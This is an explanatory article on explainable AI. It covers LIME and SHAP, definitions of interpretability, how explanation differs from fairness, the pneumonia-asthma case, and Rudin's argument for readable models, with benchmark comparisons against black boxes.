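# Explainable AI: interpretability, fairness, and explaining single predictions with LIME and SHAP

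## What explainable AI is for

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to the people who build, use or check the models, or are affected by their decisions. A bank may refuse a loan, or a hospital may put a patient on a high-risk list, because of a model's output that nobody there can explain. Researchers sometimes design models that people can understand, but more often write separate procedures to explain the outputs of models that people can't. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Rule of Thumb* that two of these procedures, LIME and SHAP, are the most common explanation methods in practice, with over 100,000 citations combined.

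### Models, features and black boxes

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. In training, an algorithm runs through past cases with known answers and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to those answers. The trained model takes a new case and returns an output, called a prediction even when it isn't about the future, such as the label "wolf" on a photograph. Each input to the model is a feature, such as a person's income, a word in a document or a patch of an image. In a typical example from Rawal and colleagues, a model takes a patient's glucose level (99), age (30), body mass index (34) and several other measurements, and returns 0.235 as the probability of diabetes.

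Developers measure such a model's accuracy by holding back some of the cases with known answers and counting how often the model gets them right. They don't need to follow the model's calculations to do this, and often nobody can. The diabetes model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. A person can read one tree, but not hundreds of them at once. A deep neural network is even harder to follow because it passes the input through many layers of arithmetic, with millions of fitted numbers that mean nothing to a doctor or a loan officer. Models whose workings a person cannot follow are called black boxes. A model can also be a black box because it is secret, as when a company sells access to the outputs but keeps the model itself private.

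Interpretable models, at the other end, are simple enough for a person to read how they reach each output. A decision tree with four or five questions is an example. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

Black-box models are usually explained post hoc, which means that a separate procedure produces an explanation of the model's output after training. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as why an applicant was refused, while a global explanation concerns the model's overall behaviour. A feature that matters a great deal across all applicants may have played no part in one applicant's case, and a feature that matters little overall may have been important in that case. Model-agnostic procedures need only the model's inputs and outputs, so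 they work on any model, including one whose internals are secret. Other procedures use the structure of a particular type of model, usually to save time.

LIME is post-hoc, local and model-agnostic, and so is SHAP in its general form. Both give each feature an attribution, a number that measures its contribution to one prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, illustrates this with a model that predicts flu. "Sneeze" and "headache" count towards flu, and "no fatigue" counts against it. A doctor can compare this short list with what she knows about flu and about the patient.

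### Who wants an explanation, and why

Developers use explanations to find faults that accuracy figures can hide. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of the held-back posts right. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The held-back posts had the same headers, so the test could not expose the problem. On a new collection of web pages, half on each subject, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%, not far above guessing. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words, did worse on the newsgroup test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%).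 Choosing by test accuracy would therefore have selected the worse model, but crowd workers without machine-learning expertise usually picked the better one when they saw explanations from both side by side.

Someone who acts on a model's output has the different problem of deciding when to trust it. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to put it into use. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when she first learns to use it, and the reasoning for a particular patient when she treats that patient. The goal in both cases is appropriate trust, which may well mean less trust. In one of the LIME experiments, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no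 husky did. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it had labelled a wolf. After people saw explanations that highlighted the snow, the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This was a favourable test, because the classifier had a single planted fault that anybody could recognise once it was highlighted, and faults in a credit model are rarely so visible.

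Scientists use explanations to learn about the world. They train a model on data about a phenomenon, explain its predictions and treat the explanations as hypotheses about the phenomenon. This last step is weak because an explanation describes the model, and different methods describe it differently. For the diabetes patient above, Rawal and colleagues compared SHAP with their own method, which scores a feature by how much knowing its value helps to predict the model's output. Both methods ranked glucose as the most important feature and found that it lowered the predicted risk. However, being 30 years old lowered the predicted risk according to their method and raised it according to SHAP. The methods measure different things, so both results may be correct, but neither supports a conclusion about age and diabetes.

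Explanations also help people check whether a model discriminates, meaning that it treats applicants worse because of a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity. In the list of aims that *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) takes from Langer and colleagues, fairness is the concern of regulators and of the people whom decisions affect. Neither group normally has the model itself, so auditors often train a mimic, a second model that reproduces the first one's outputs, and explain the mimic instead. Rawal and colleagues show that the resulting explanations depend on which mimic the auditor chose, so a company under investigation can challenge them on that ground.

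Finally, the person affected by a decision may need an explanation. Someone refused a loan may want to know the reasons in order to contest them, or to learn what would have to change before applying again. A list of 30 attributions helps little with either. Regulators may demand formal documentation, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that this can conflict with the simplicity end users want. An accurate explanation that satisfies one audience may therefore fail another.

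Much of the public argument for explainable AI concerns people affected by decisions, but in practice most of its users are people who build models. Interviews for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found that the users of local explanations were overwhelmingly engineers and data scientists, mostly auditing models before release, and that organisations seldom showed these explanations to end users. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Understanding patterns in data and enhancing trust were each a goal for 58.8% of them, debugging for 52.9%, and compliance with regulations for only 8.8%. The sample was small and self-selected, but the order of these goals agrees with the earlier interviews.

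### From expert systems to SHAP

People wanted explanations from AI programs before modern machine learning. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system that used rules supplied by human specialists to advise physicians on infections. Its developers recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that its explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed the program's current rule in the programming language LISP. At their weekly meetings, the team realised that displaying the rule in English would show a physician why the program was asking its question. Randall Davis then turned RULE into two commands, WHY and HOW.

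*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It lists what it has established so far, including that the organism is rod-shaped, and prints the rule it is trying to apply: if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) for a particular family of bacteria. If the physician types WHY again, the program gives the larger goal that this one serves. Typing HOW instead traces a fact to its source, such as a laboratory result that the physician had entered four questions earlier.

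MYCIN's explanations showed the rules the program ran on, so they could hardly misdescribe its reasoning, an advantage that later explanations lack. They still sometimes left users dissatisfied, because MYCIN contained no knowledge of why its rules held. A student who asked for the medical reason for a rule got only the rule. The developers eventually listed five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Persuasion can conflict with the later idea of appropriate trust, since an explanation can also persuade a user to accept a wrong answer.

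Expert systems lost popularity in the 1990s, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), largely because much of what experts know is implicit and hard to write down as rules. The same survey traces the abbreviation XAI to *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004), which describes a system in a training game for US Army officers. After a mission, the player could click on a computer-controlled soldier and choose from a menu of questions about what his platoon was doing. The paper cites MYCIN as a forerunner.

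By then, models that learn from data were replacing hand-written rules, which meant losing the kind of trace that MYCIN could print. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year programme on the problem in May 2017 and made the abbreviation XAI popular. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because it was interested in the psychology of explanation. The explanations were meant for end users, such as an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue. Eleven teams developed techniques, and about 12,700 people eventually took part in the programme's user studies. Turek reported in *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) that people preferred systems that gave explanations, but that the explanations improved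 their performance only on tasks difficult enough for help to matter.

The two most widely adopted methods both came from the University of Washington. LIME, published in 2016, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour near that case. A year later Lundberg and Lee published SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the features. Their paper also showed that LIME and five other methods produce explanations of the same mathematical form.

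### The field in 2026

SHAP has since become a default for tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns like a spreadsheet. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such data SHAP's original domain and still its strongest fit. Reviews of medical research show how widely it is used. Of the 22 studies with explanation methods in *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, 21 used SHAP and one used LIME. Of the 47 models that reported a method in *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections*, 27 used SHAP. SHAP is less common for images. Of the 32 studies in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, only two used it, while 21 used Grad-CAM or a related method, which draws a heat map over the image from signals inside the network.

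The popularity of an explanation method is weak evidence of its quality. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that 70.6% used feature attribution. When asked how they had chosen their method, 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% cited popularity, and only 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it. About 44% did not know how to check whether an explanation was any good. A similar share felt that explanations had helped them significantly, but this is encouraging only to the extent that they could judge whether the explanations had helped.

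Research has shifted away from attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model sort 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 18% covered attribution, 19% covered mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, and 31% covered ways to explain models through human-readable concepts. Some papers fell into more than one group. Large language models are one reason for the shift. By default, SHAP queries a model about 500 times to explain a single prediction and LIME about 5,000 times, according to Rawal and colleagues. That takes seconds with a small model on a laptop, but every query to a commercial language model costs money.

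### A model small enough to check by hand

Lundberg and Lee tested explanation methods on a made-up sickness score small enough to work through by hand. It depends on two features, fever and cough, each either present or absent. The score is 5 when exactly one is present, 2 when both are, and 0 when neither is.

| Fever | Cough | Sickness score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | 5 |
| No | Yes | 5 |
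| Yes | Yes | 2 |

The model is medically absurd, since a second symptom makes the patient less sick, but it is a useful test case because the four rows are the entire model and anyone can compare an explanation with them. A patient with both symptoms has a score of 2. Adding a cough raises a healthy person's score by 5, but lowers the score of someone with a fever by 3. Both effects are true of the model, but an attribution gives only one number for the cough's contribution.

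## Telling interpretability, explanation and fairness apart

A model is interpretable to a reader who can follow how it reaches its outputs. An explanation is an account that someone gives of an output. Fairness is about how an institution treats people. A doctor who has seen the four rows of the sickness score knows the whole model, but she may not know how to explain a score of 2 to a patient, or whether a clinic that sees patients in order of their scores treats them fairly.

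Many authors use these words differently. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as interchangeable and notes that this is common. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability and vice versa, which makes the literature hard to follow even for specialists. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, add that researchers disagree about whom explainable AI is for and how to measure its success. A bank that promises a "transparent" credit model could therefore mean any one of three separate things: that it will publish a rule customers can read, send reasons with each refusal, or report how often it approves men and women.

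### What it means to follow a model

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that papers often called models interpretable without defining the term, and that they used it to mean several different things. The strictest meaning is simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the model's fitted numbers and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The sickness score easily passes this test. Passing depends more on a model's size than on its type. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, which a person can do for five features but not for 50,000. Lipton argues that a large linear model or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A person may still be able to trace one case down a single path of a tree that is too big to take in as a whole.

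Decomposability means that each part of the model makes sense on its own. A decision tree branch such as "diastolic blood pressure over 150" is easy to understand, but a weight on an anonymous or heavily processed feature isn't. Even a weight on a familiar feature can mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model may associate flu vaccination with higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its features also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Presumably this is because vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated, so without those features vaccination partly stands in for vulnerability.

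Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. We can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, even on new data, but we have no such guarantee for deep networks. The guarantee is useful to an engineer who retrains a model every week, but it doesn't explain why the model refused a particular applicant.

The common claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks is therefore true of how they are trained but doubtful in other respects. A linear model often needs heavily engineered features to match a network's accuracy, which makes its parts harder to understand.

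Lipton puts post-hoc explanations in a separate category because they can convey useful information without showing how the model works. People's explanations of their own decisions are of this kind. They are often useful, though nobody can trace the workings of the brain behind them. Lipton also warns that such explanations can be false. Universities have attributed admissions decisions to qualities such as "leadership" when the real basis was race or gender, and developers who tune a procedure until its explanations satisfy people may also end up with misleading ones. He asks anyone who claims interpretability to say which kind they mean and give evidence for it.

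### When accuracy is not enough

Many models need no explanation, either because their mistakes have no serious consequences or because engineers have studied the problem so thoroughly that people trust the system without one. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the examples of sorting post by postal code and avoiding aircraft collisions.

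They argue that the need for interpretability comes from incompleteness, meaning that the designers could not write down everything they wanted from the system. This differs from uncertainty, which engineers can calculate, as when they estimate a missile's position. A lender who wants "fair" loan decisions may be unable to put fairness into a formula, and may never think to test for some kinds of bias. A clinical system that optimises patients' cholesterol may ignore whether they will take the prescribed drugs. Accuracy figures don't reveal such gaps, because the test only measures what the designers specified. A person who knows the real goal might notice what is missing by reading an explanation.

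*Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that interpretability is usually only a means to some further end, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination. It recommends stating that end directly, since there may be ways to reach it without interpreting the model. A lender who can say exactly what counts as discrimination may learn more from counting decisions than from studying the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede part of this, noting that researchers on fairness and privacy have formally defined some of their criteria and made progress without interpretability. Their argument for interpretability is strongest for goals that nobody has yet defined.

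They also distinguish three levels at which researchers can test interpretability:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real people doing the real task. Researchers might test whether doctors diagnose patients better with the explanations than without them, and compare the result with the help that a human colleague's explanations give. This is the strongest evidence and the most expensive.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses real people and a simpler task. Laypeople might see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, or say what would have to change to get a different output.
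- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. Researchers measure some stand-in for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree, which is reasonable only if earlier experiments have shown that people understand shallower trees better.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the evaluation should match the claim. For example, showing that a method produces shallower decision trees does not show that loan officers will make better decisions with them.

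### What people want to know when they ask why

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Perhaps the most important finding, in his view, is that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. He calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil.

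The right answer depends on the foil, which is often unstated. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, which being hot would explain equally well. A good answer cites a difference between the fact and the foil, which also keeps it short. In another of Miller's examples, a program labels a picture as a spider rather than a beetle. Citing the animal's eight legs, compared with a beetle's six, is enough without mentioning eyes or wings.

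The sickness score works the same way. If a patient with both symptoms asks why her score is 2 rather than 0, the answer is that she has a fever and a cough. If she asks why it is 2 rather than the 5 she had yesterday with only a fever, the answer is the cough, which lowered it.

Miller also found that people rarely want all the causes of an event. They select one or two, often the unusual ones, and they find causes more satisfying than probabilities. They also tailor their explanations to what the listener seems to know. Miller therefore argues that a program that displays a complete chain of causes has not necessarily explained anything to a layperson.

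When a bank refuses someone a loan and he asks why, his question could have at least three foils. He may be asking why the bank refused him rather than approving him, why it refused him when it approved his neighbour, or why it refused him this year when it approved him last year. The first question calls for a comparison with the bank's threshold, the second with the neighbour's record and the third with his own earlier record, so the bank has to ask which he means or guess.

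Most of this research concerns people explaining everyday events to each other, so it may not carry over fully to models. There is some direct evidence that it does. Miller cites user studies by Lim and Dey in which "why not?" was a common question about software that adapts to its surroundings. Some philosophers deny that every why-question has a foil. According to Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, people who ask out of curiosity may want the whole chain of causes. A developer looking for an unknown fault may want it too.

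Selecting causes also makes it easier to mislead. Miller points out that someone who wants to create trust might prefer a convincing explanation to a more likely one. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) distinguish explanations, which give the actual reasons for a decision, from justifications, which give good reasons for it. The two coincide only when the actual reasons were good. An explanation that mentions only one of ten causes can still be faithful, meaning it matches what the model does, as long as that cause really affected the output.

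### Three lenders

Suppose that three lenders each receive applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar financial records.

The first lender uses a points card. An applicant needs two points for a loan and gets one each for having a steady income, having no missed payments and being a woman. A woman with a steady income and a missed payment gets the loan, while a man with the same record doesn't. Staff can apply the card in seconds, but the lender keeps it secret from applicants and gives no reasons when it refuses them.

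The second lender uses a model that nobody can follow, and also gives no reasons. Anyone with a list of its decisions can confirm that it approves 600 of the men and 600 of the women. Equal approval rates are only one measure of fairness. If this model picked out reliable men but chose women at random, reliable women would be approved less often than reliable men.

The third lender's black box uses sex as a feature and approves 700 women but only 500 men. When it refuses a man, the lender runs his case again with only the sex changed. If the model then approves the loan, the lender tells him in the letter that a woman with his record would have got it. This explanation is faithful even though the decision is unjust, and the lender can give it without understanding how the model works.

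| Lender | Staff can follow the model | Applicants get a faithful explanation | Equal approval rates for men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret points card | Yes | No | No |
| Black box without reasons | No | No | Yes |
| Black box with honest letters | No | Yes | No |

Each lender has exactly one of the three properties, so none of the properties guarantees either of the others. In practice, though, having one can help achieve another. Anyone who reads the points card will notice the line about women, and the honest letter gives a refused man grounds to complain, but someone has to act on what they find. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) similarly argues that a readable model may use its features properly and still need separate measurements to establish whether it is fair. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for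 High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues for readable models for other reasons.

A Finnish case shows authorities treating discrimination and explanation as separate demands. The lender Svea Ekonomi refused a customer credit for an online purchase because of a statistical score based on gender, age, language and place of residence, without assessing his own finances. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* reports that Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled this direct discrimination on multiple grounds and set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. The decision came in March 2018. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company replied that no outside body should define credit criteria. EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* describes a separate decision, in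 which another authority ordered the company to tell the customer about the logic of its automated decision. That explanation would not by itself have made the score less discriminatory.

Explanations can themselves be unfair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that researchers should assess the fairness of explanations separately from the fairness of predictions. For example, a lender might approve men and women equally often but give men more accurate reasons for its decisions. The survey also argues that model-agnostic post-hoc methods can't reliably certify that a model is fair.

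### Whether "interpretable" can have an exact meaning

Lipton wanted authors to choose among several definitions of interpretability. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) reports that Murphy went further in 2023, claiming that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will, because it depends on the user and the task.

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) reply that a definition can be mathematical and still include the user. They propose four conditions for interpretability. The user must be able to predict the model's outputs. The model must discard information irrelevant to the task. Its concepts must mean what the user means by them, so that "red" in the model covers the things the user calls red. The model must also have a structure the user can reason about.

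They illustrate the last condition with a model much like the sickness score and two users, a student and a researcher. The student can only think in terms of adding up points. To match the first three rows of the sickness score, he has to give 5 points for a fever and 5 for a cough, but this predicts 10 for a patient with both, and the model gives 2. The researcher can also handle a correction that applies when both symptoms are present. With *f* and *c* equal to 1 for a symptom that is present and 0 for one that is absent, she can write:

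score = 5*f* + 5*c* − 8 × max(0, *f* + *c* − 1)

This matches all four rows, so the same model is interpretable to the researcher and not to the student.

The definition is hard to verify, because confirming that a user can predict every output would require checking every possible input. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. The condition about irrelevant information is meant to make this manageable by shrinking the input. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP fail that condition, because they work with the original features and don't guarantee a smaller set that keeps all the relevant information. The definition also assumes we already know which kinds of models a user can reason about. Finding that out for real loan officers would still take experiments with them, so the definition only partly answers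 Murphy's objection.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives explanations their own formal definition and proves that common post-hoc methods are uninformative when nothing is known about the model. They become informative under suitable assumptions, as SHAP does for shallow decision trees. The paper informally conjectures that only a model that is already simple can have useful local explanations for every case, which would make these explanations most dependable for simple models, where they are least needed.

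Other researchers doubt that any definition can identify the best explanation without specifying what the explanation is for. Freiesleben and König give the example of counterfactual explanations, which describe a changed version of a case that would have received a different decision. "You would have got the loan if you were ten years younger" helps an applicant who suspects age discrimination, but not one who wants to know how to get a loan next time. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly argues that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and on what they want to do with the explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) adds that many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network can pass the same strict causal tests, so passing them doesn't single out one explanation as correct.

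Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should judge interpretability work by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. This standard is hard to meet even for people who support it. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

An explanation must do more than serve a purpose. A lender may want fewer complaints, and a soothing but false letter could achieve that. Freiesleben and König avoid this problem by requiring explanations to be faithful to the actual decision process as well as useful. The purpose then determines which true things about a model a particular person should hear.

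### Stating the task

Four questions turn a general wish for transparency into a task that someone can choose a method for and later check:

1. Which output needs explaining? It may be one refusal, or the pattern of approvals across all applicants.
2. Compared with what? The foil may be an approval, a neighbour's result or last year's decision.
3. For whom? A doctor at a bedside needs something she can grasp quickly, while an auditor looking for discrimination may have hours and know more statistics.
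4. To support which action? An applicant who plans to reapply needs a different explanation from one who plans to contest the decision. If the action is to correct unequal approval rates, the lender should count its decisions before it explains any of them.

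## Choosing between a readable model and an explained black box

A lender that has to give reasons for its decisions can train a model that its staff can read, or train a black box and explain the outputs afterwards. A readable model doesn't need a separate explanation, which could misrepresent how the model reached a decision. The usual worry is that a readable model will be less accurate, and researchers disagree about how often that happens.

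### The main readable models

A scoring system is a linear model with few features and whole-number weights. Criminologists were writing them by hand in 1928, and algorithms can now fit them to data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* reproduces a five-line score for the risk that someone released from prison will be arrested within three years. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for his age and one for the arrests, for a predicted risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record gets one point for the arrests but loses one for being at least 40, which leaves zero points and a predicted risk of 26.9%.

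A rule list is a series of if-then rules. The reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that fits. The sickness score needs only two rules and a default: if the patient has both fever and cough, the score is 2; otherwise, if she has either, it is 5; otherwise, it is 0.

A decision tree asks one question at a time. For the sickness score it would ask about fever, then about cough, and end in four leaves. Older tree algorithms such as CART, from 1984, choose one question after another and never reconsider the tree as a whole. Newer ones search for the tree or rule list that minimises

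share of training cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules or leaves

If *λ* is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it corrects at least 1% of the training cases. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that trees got a reputation for mediocre accuracy because people judged them all by CART.

A generalised additive model fits a separate curve for each feature and adds up the contributions from all the curves. Unlike a linear model's straight lines, these curves can bend, so the predicted risk of re-arrest can fall with age and then level off. An explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, is an additive model that builds its curves from many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It can also include terms for pairs of features.

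### One prediction from an additive model

Suppose an additive model predicts whether a 70-year-old pneumonia patient with low blood pressure and asthma will die. The numbers below are invented.

| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 |
| Age 70 | +0.8 |
| Low blood pressure | +0.6 |
| Asthma | −0.3 |
| Total | −1.1 |

The total is on a scale called log-odds, and the model converts it to a probability:

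1 / (1 + e^1.1) ≈ 0.25

The patient's risk is therefore 25%. Without the asthma term, the total would be −0.8 and the risk 31%. These contributions explain the prediction exactly because the model calculates the risk from them.

Adding up separate contributions also limits what the model can represent. If all four rows of the sickness score are equally common, the best additive fit (by squared error) gives 2, 3, 3 and 4 instead of 0, 5, 5 and 2, and is wrong by 2 in every row. A pair term, like the earlier −8 correction for patients with both symptoms, allows a perfect fit, but the reader then has to consider the two symptoms together.

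### Asthma and pneumonia

The asthma term in the table is based on a real case. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a rule-based model trained on the same data contained a rule that asthma lowered the risk, although doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which was so effective that fewer of them died. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that had lowered their risk. The researchers could not tell what else the neural network had learned, so they chose a simpler, less accurate model.

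Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) with an additive model that included terms for pairs of features. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but this time anyone could see the effect on a graph, and the researchers could remove or redraw that one term.

Testing on held-back patients would not have exposed the fault, because those patients had received the same care as the patients in the training data. Doctors found it by reading the model, and only because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A post-hoc explanation of the neural network might also have shown the asthma effect, but the doctors would have had to trust the explanation, and removing one effect from a neural network is much harder than deleting a term from a readable model.

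### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should stop using explained black boxes for decisions that seriously affect someone's life. If a second, simpler model could explain a black box by imitating it perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If the simpler model agrees with the black box on only 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a reader can't tell whether her own case is one of them. Even when the outputs agree, the two models may use different features. For example, a model that uses race can closely imitate one that uses age and criminal record but not race, because these characteristics are correlated.

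People put up with this because they think that black boxes are more accurate. Rudin replies that an equally accurate readable model often exists. For many datasets, very different models have almost the same error. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models of a chosen kind whose training error is within a margin *θ* of the lowest possible:

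error(*f*) ≤ error(best model) + *θ*

If the best model misclassifies 20% of cases and the margin is one percentage point, every model with an error of up to 21% belongs to the set. A large and varied set probably contains some simple models. The researchers can prove this only under assumptions about how closely simple models approximate complex ones, but they also suggest a quick test. If several standard algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset, the set is probably large and a simple model is worth looking for.

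Rudin's later work attributes large Rashomon sets to noise. Two people with identical records may behave differently after release, and a more complex model can't predict the difference. By contrast, a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a more complex model can keep improving. Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate work on images and language for this reason.

The best-known example is a comparison with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions and whose fairness is disputed. An algorithm called CORELS took less than a minute to find this rule list:

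1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County, Florida, a shorter model had similar rates of false positives and false negatives. The shorter model is also easier to apply correctly. If clerks mistyped 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms would contain an error.

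The comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence against complex models because, as Rudin points out, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. FICO's 2018 credit-scoring competition was a more direct test. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team, which included Rudin, instead submitted an additive model that was at least as accurate as the black boxes, and it won a prize.

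An explanation can be incomplete without being false, so the claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong. For example, a lender might truthfully tell a man it rejected that its black box would have approved a woman with the same record. This states one fact about the model without imitating the rest of its behavior, but it may tell him very little. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, uninformative explanations are a minor problem for debugging but a serious one in legal or safety-critical settings, where people expect to rely on them.

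### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Whether a readable model is as accurate as a black box has to be measured for each kind of data. For tabular data, one public comparison is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a continuously updated leaderboard built on 51 datasets chosen by hand from 1,053. Models get Elo ratings, as chess players do, with a default random forest fixed at 1,000. A lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reprints the leaderboard from the autumn of 2026. In the table below, regression means predicting a number and classification means predicting a category. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was than the listed model's, averaged over the datasets.

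| Model | Overall | Regression | Classification | Best method's error lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 988 | 435 | 1,070 | 33.8% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,150 | 1,302 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 1,515 | 1,416 | 17.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 2,395 | 1,920 | 4.4% |

The ratings imply that LightGBM would beat an EBM about 71% of the time overall, 66% in classification and 89% in regression. The regression figure is uncertain because it is based on only 13 datasets. Much of LightGBM's lead comes from tuning and from averaging several versions of the model. With default settings, the two have nearly the same rating, 1,184 for LightGBM and 1,192 for the EBM.

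The gap to foundation models is much larger. These neural networks are trained in advance on many tables and then predict from a new table's examples without further training. One of them, Kumo-Tabular, would beat an EBM about 98% of the time. The 2026 leaderboard is hard to reconcile with Rudin's 2025 claim, if applied to tables in general, that complex neural networks had made no real progress on many noisy problems "because they can't".

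One model's lead over another can be very small. Researchers often score yes-or-no predictions by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), explainable boosting machines (EBMs) had a mean AUC of 0.9188 over 40 datasets, against 0.9174 for LightGBM and 0.9168 for XGBoost, both boosted-tree methods. The EBM's lead came from 16 synthetic datasets, and the three were practically equal on the 24 real ones. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.8430 for an EBM and 0.8440 for the foundation model TabICL. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

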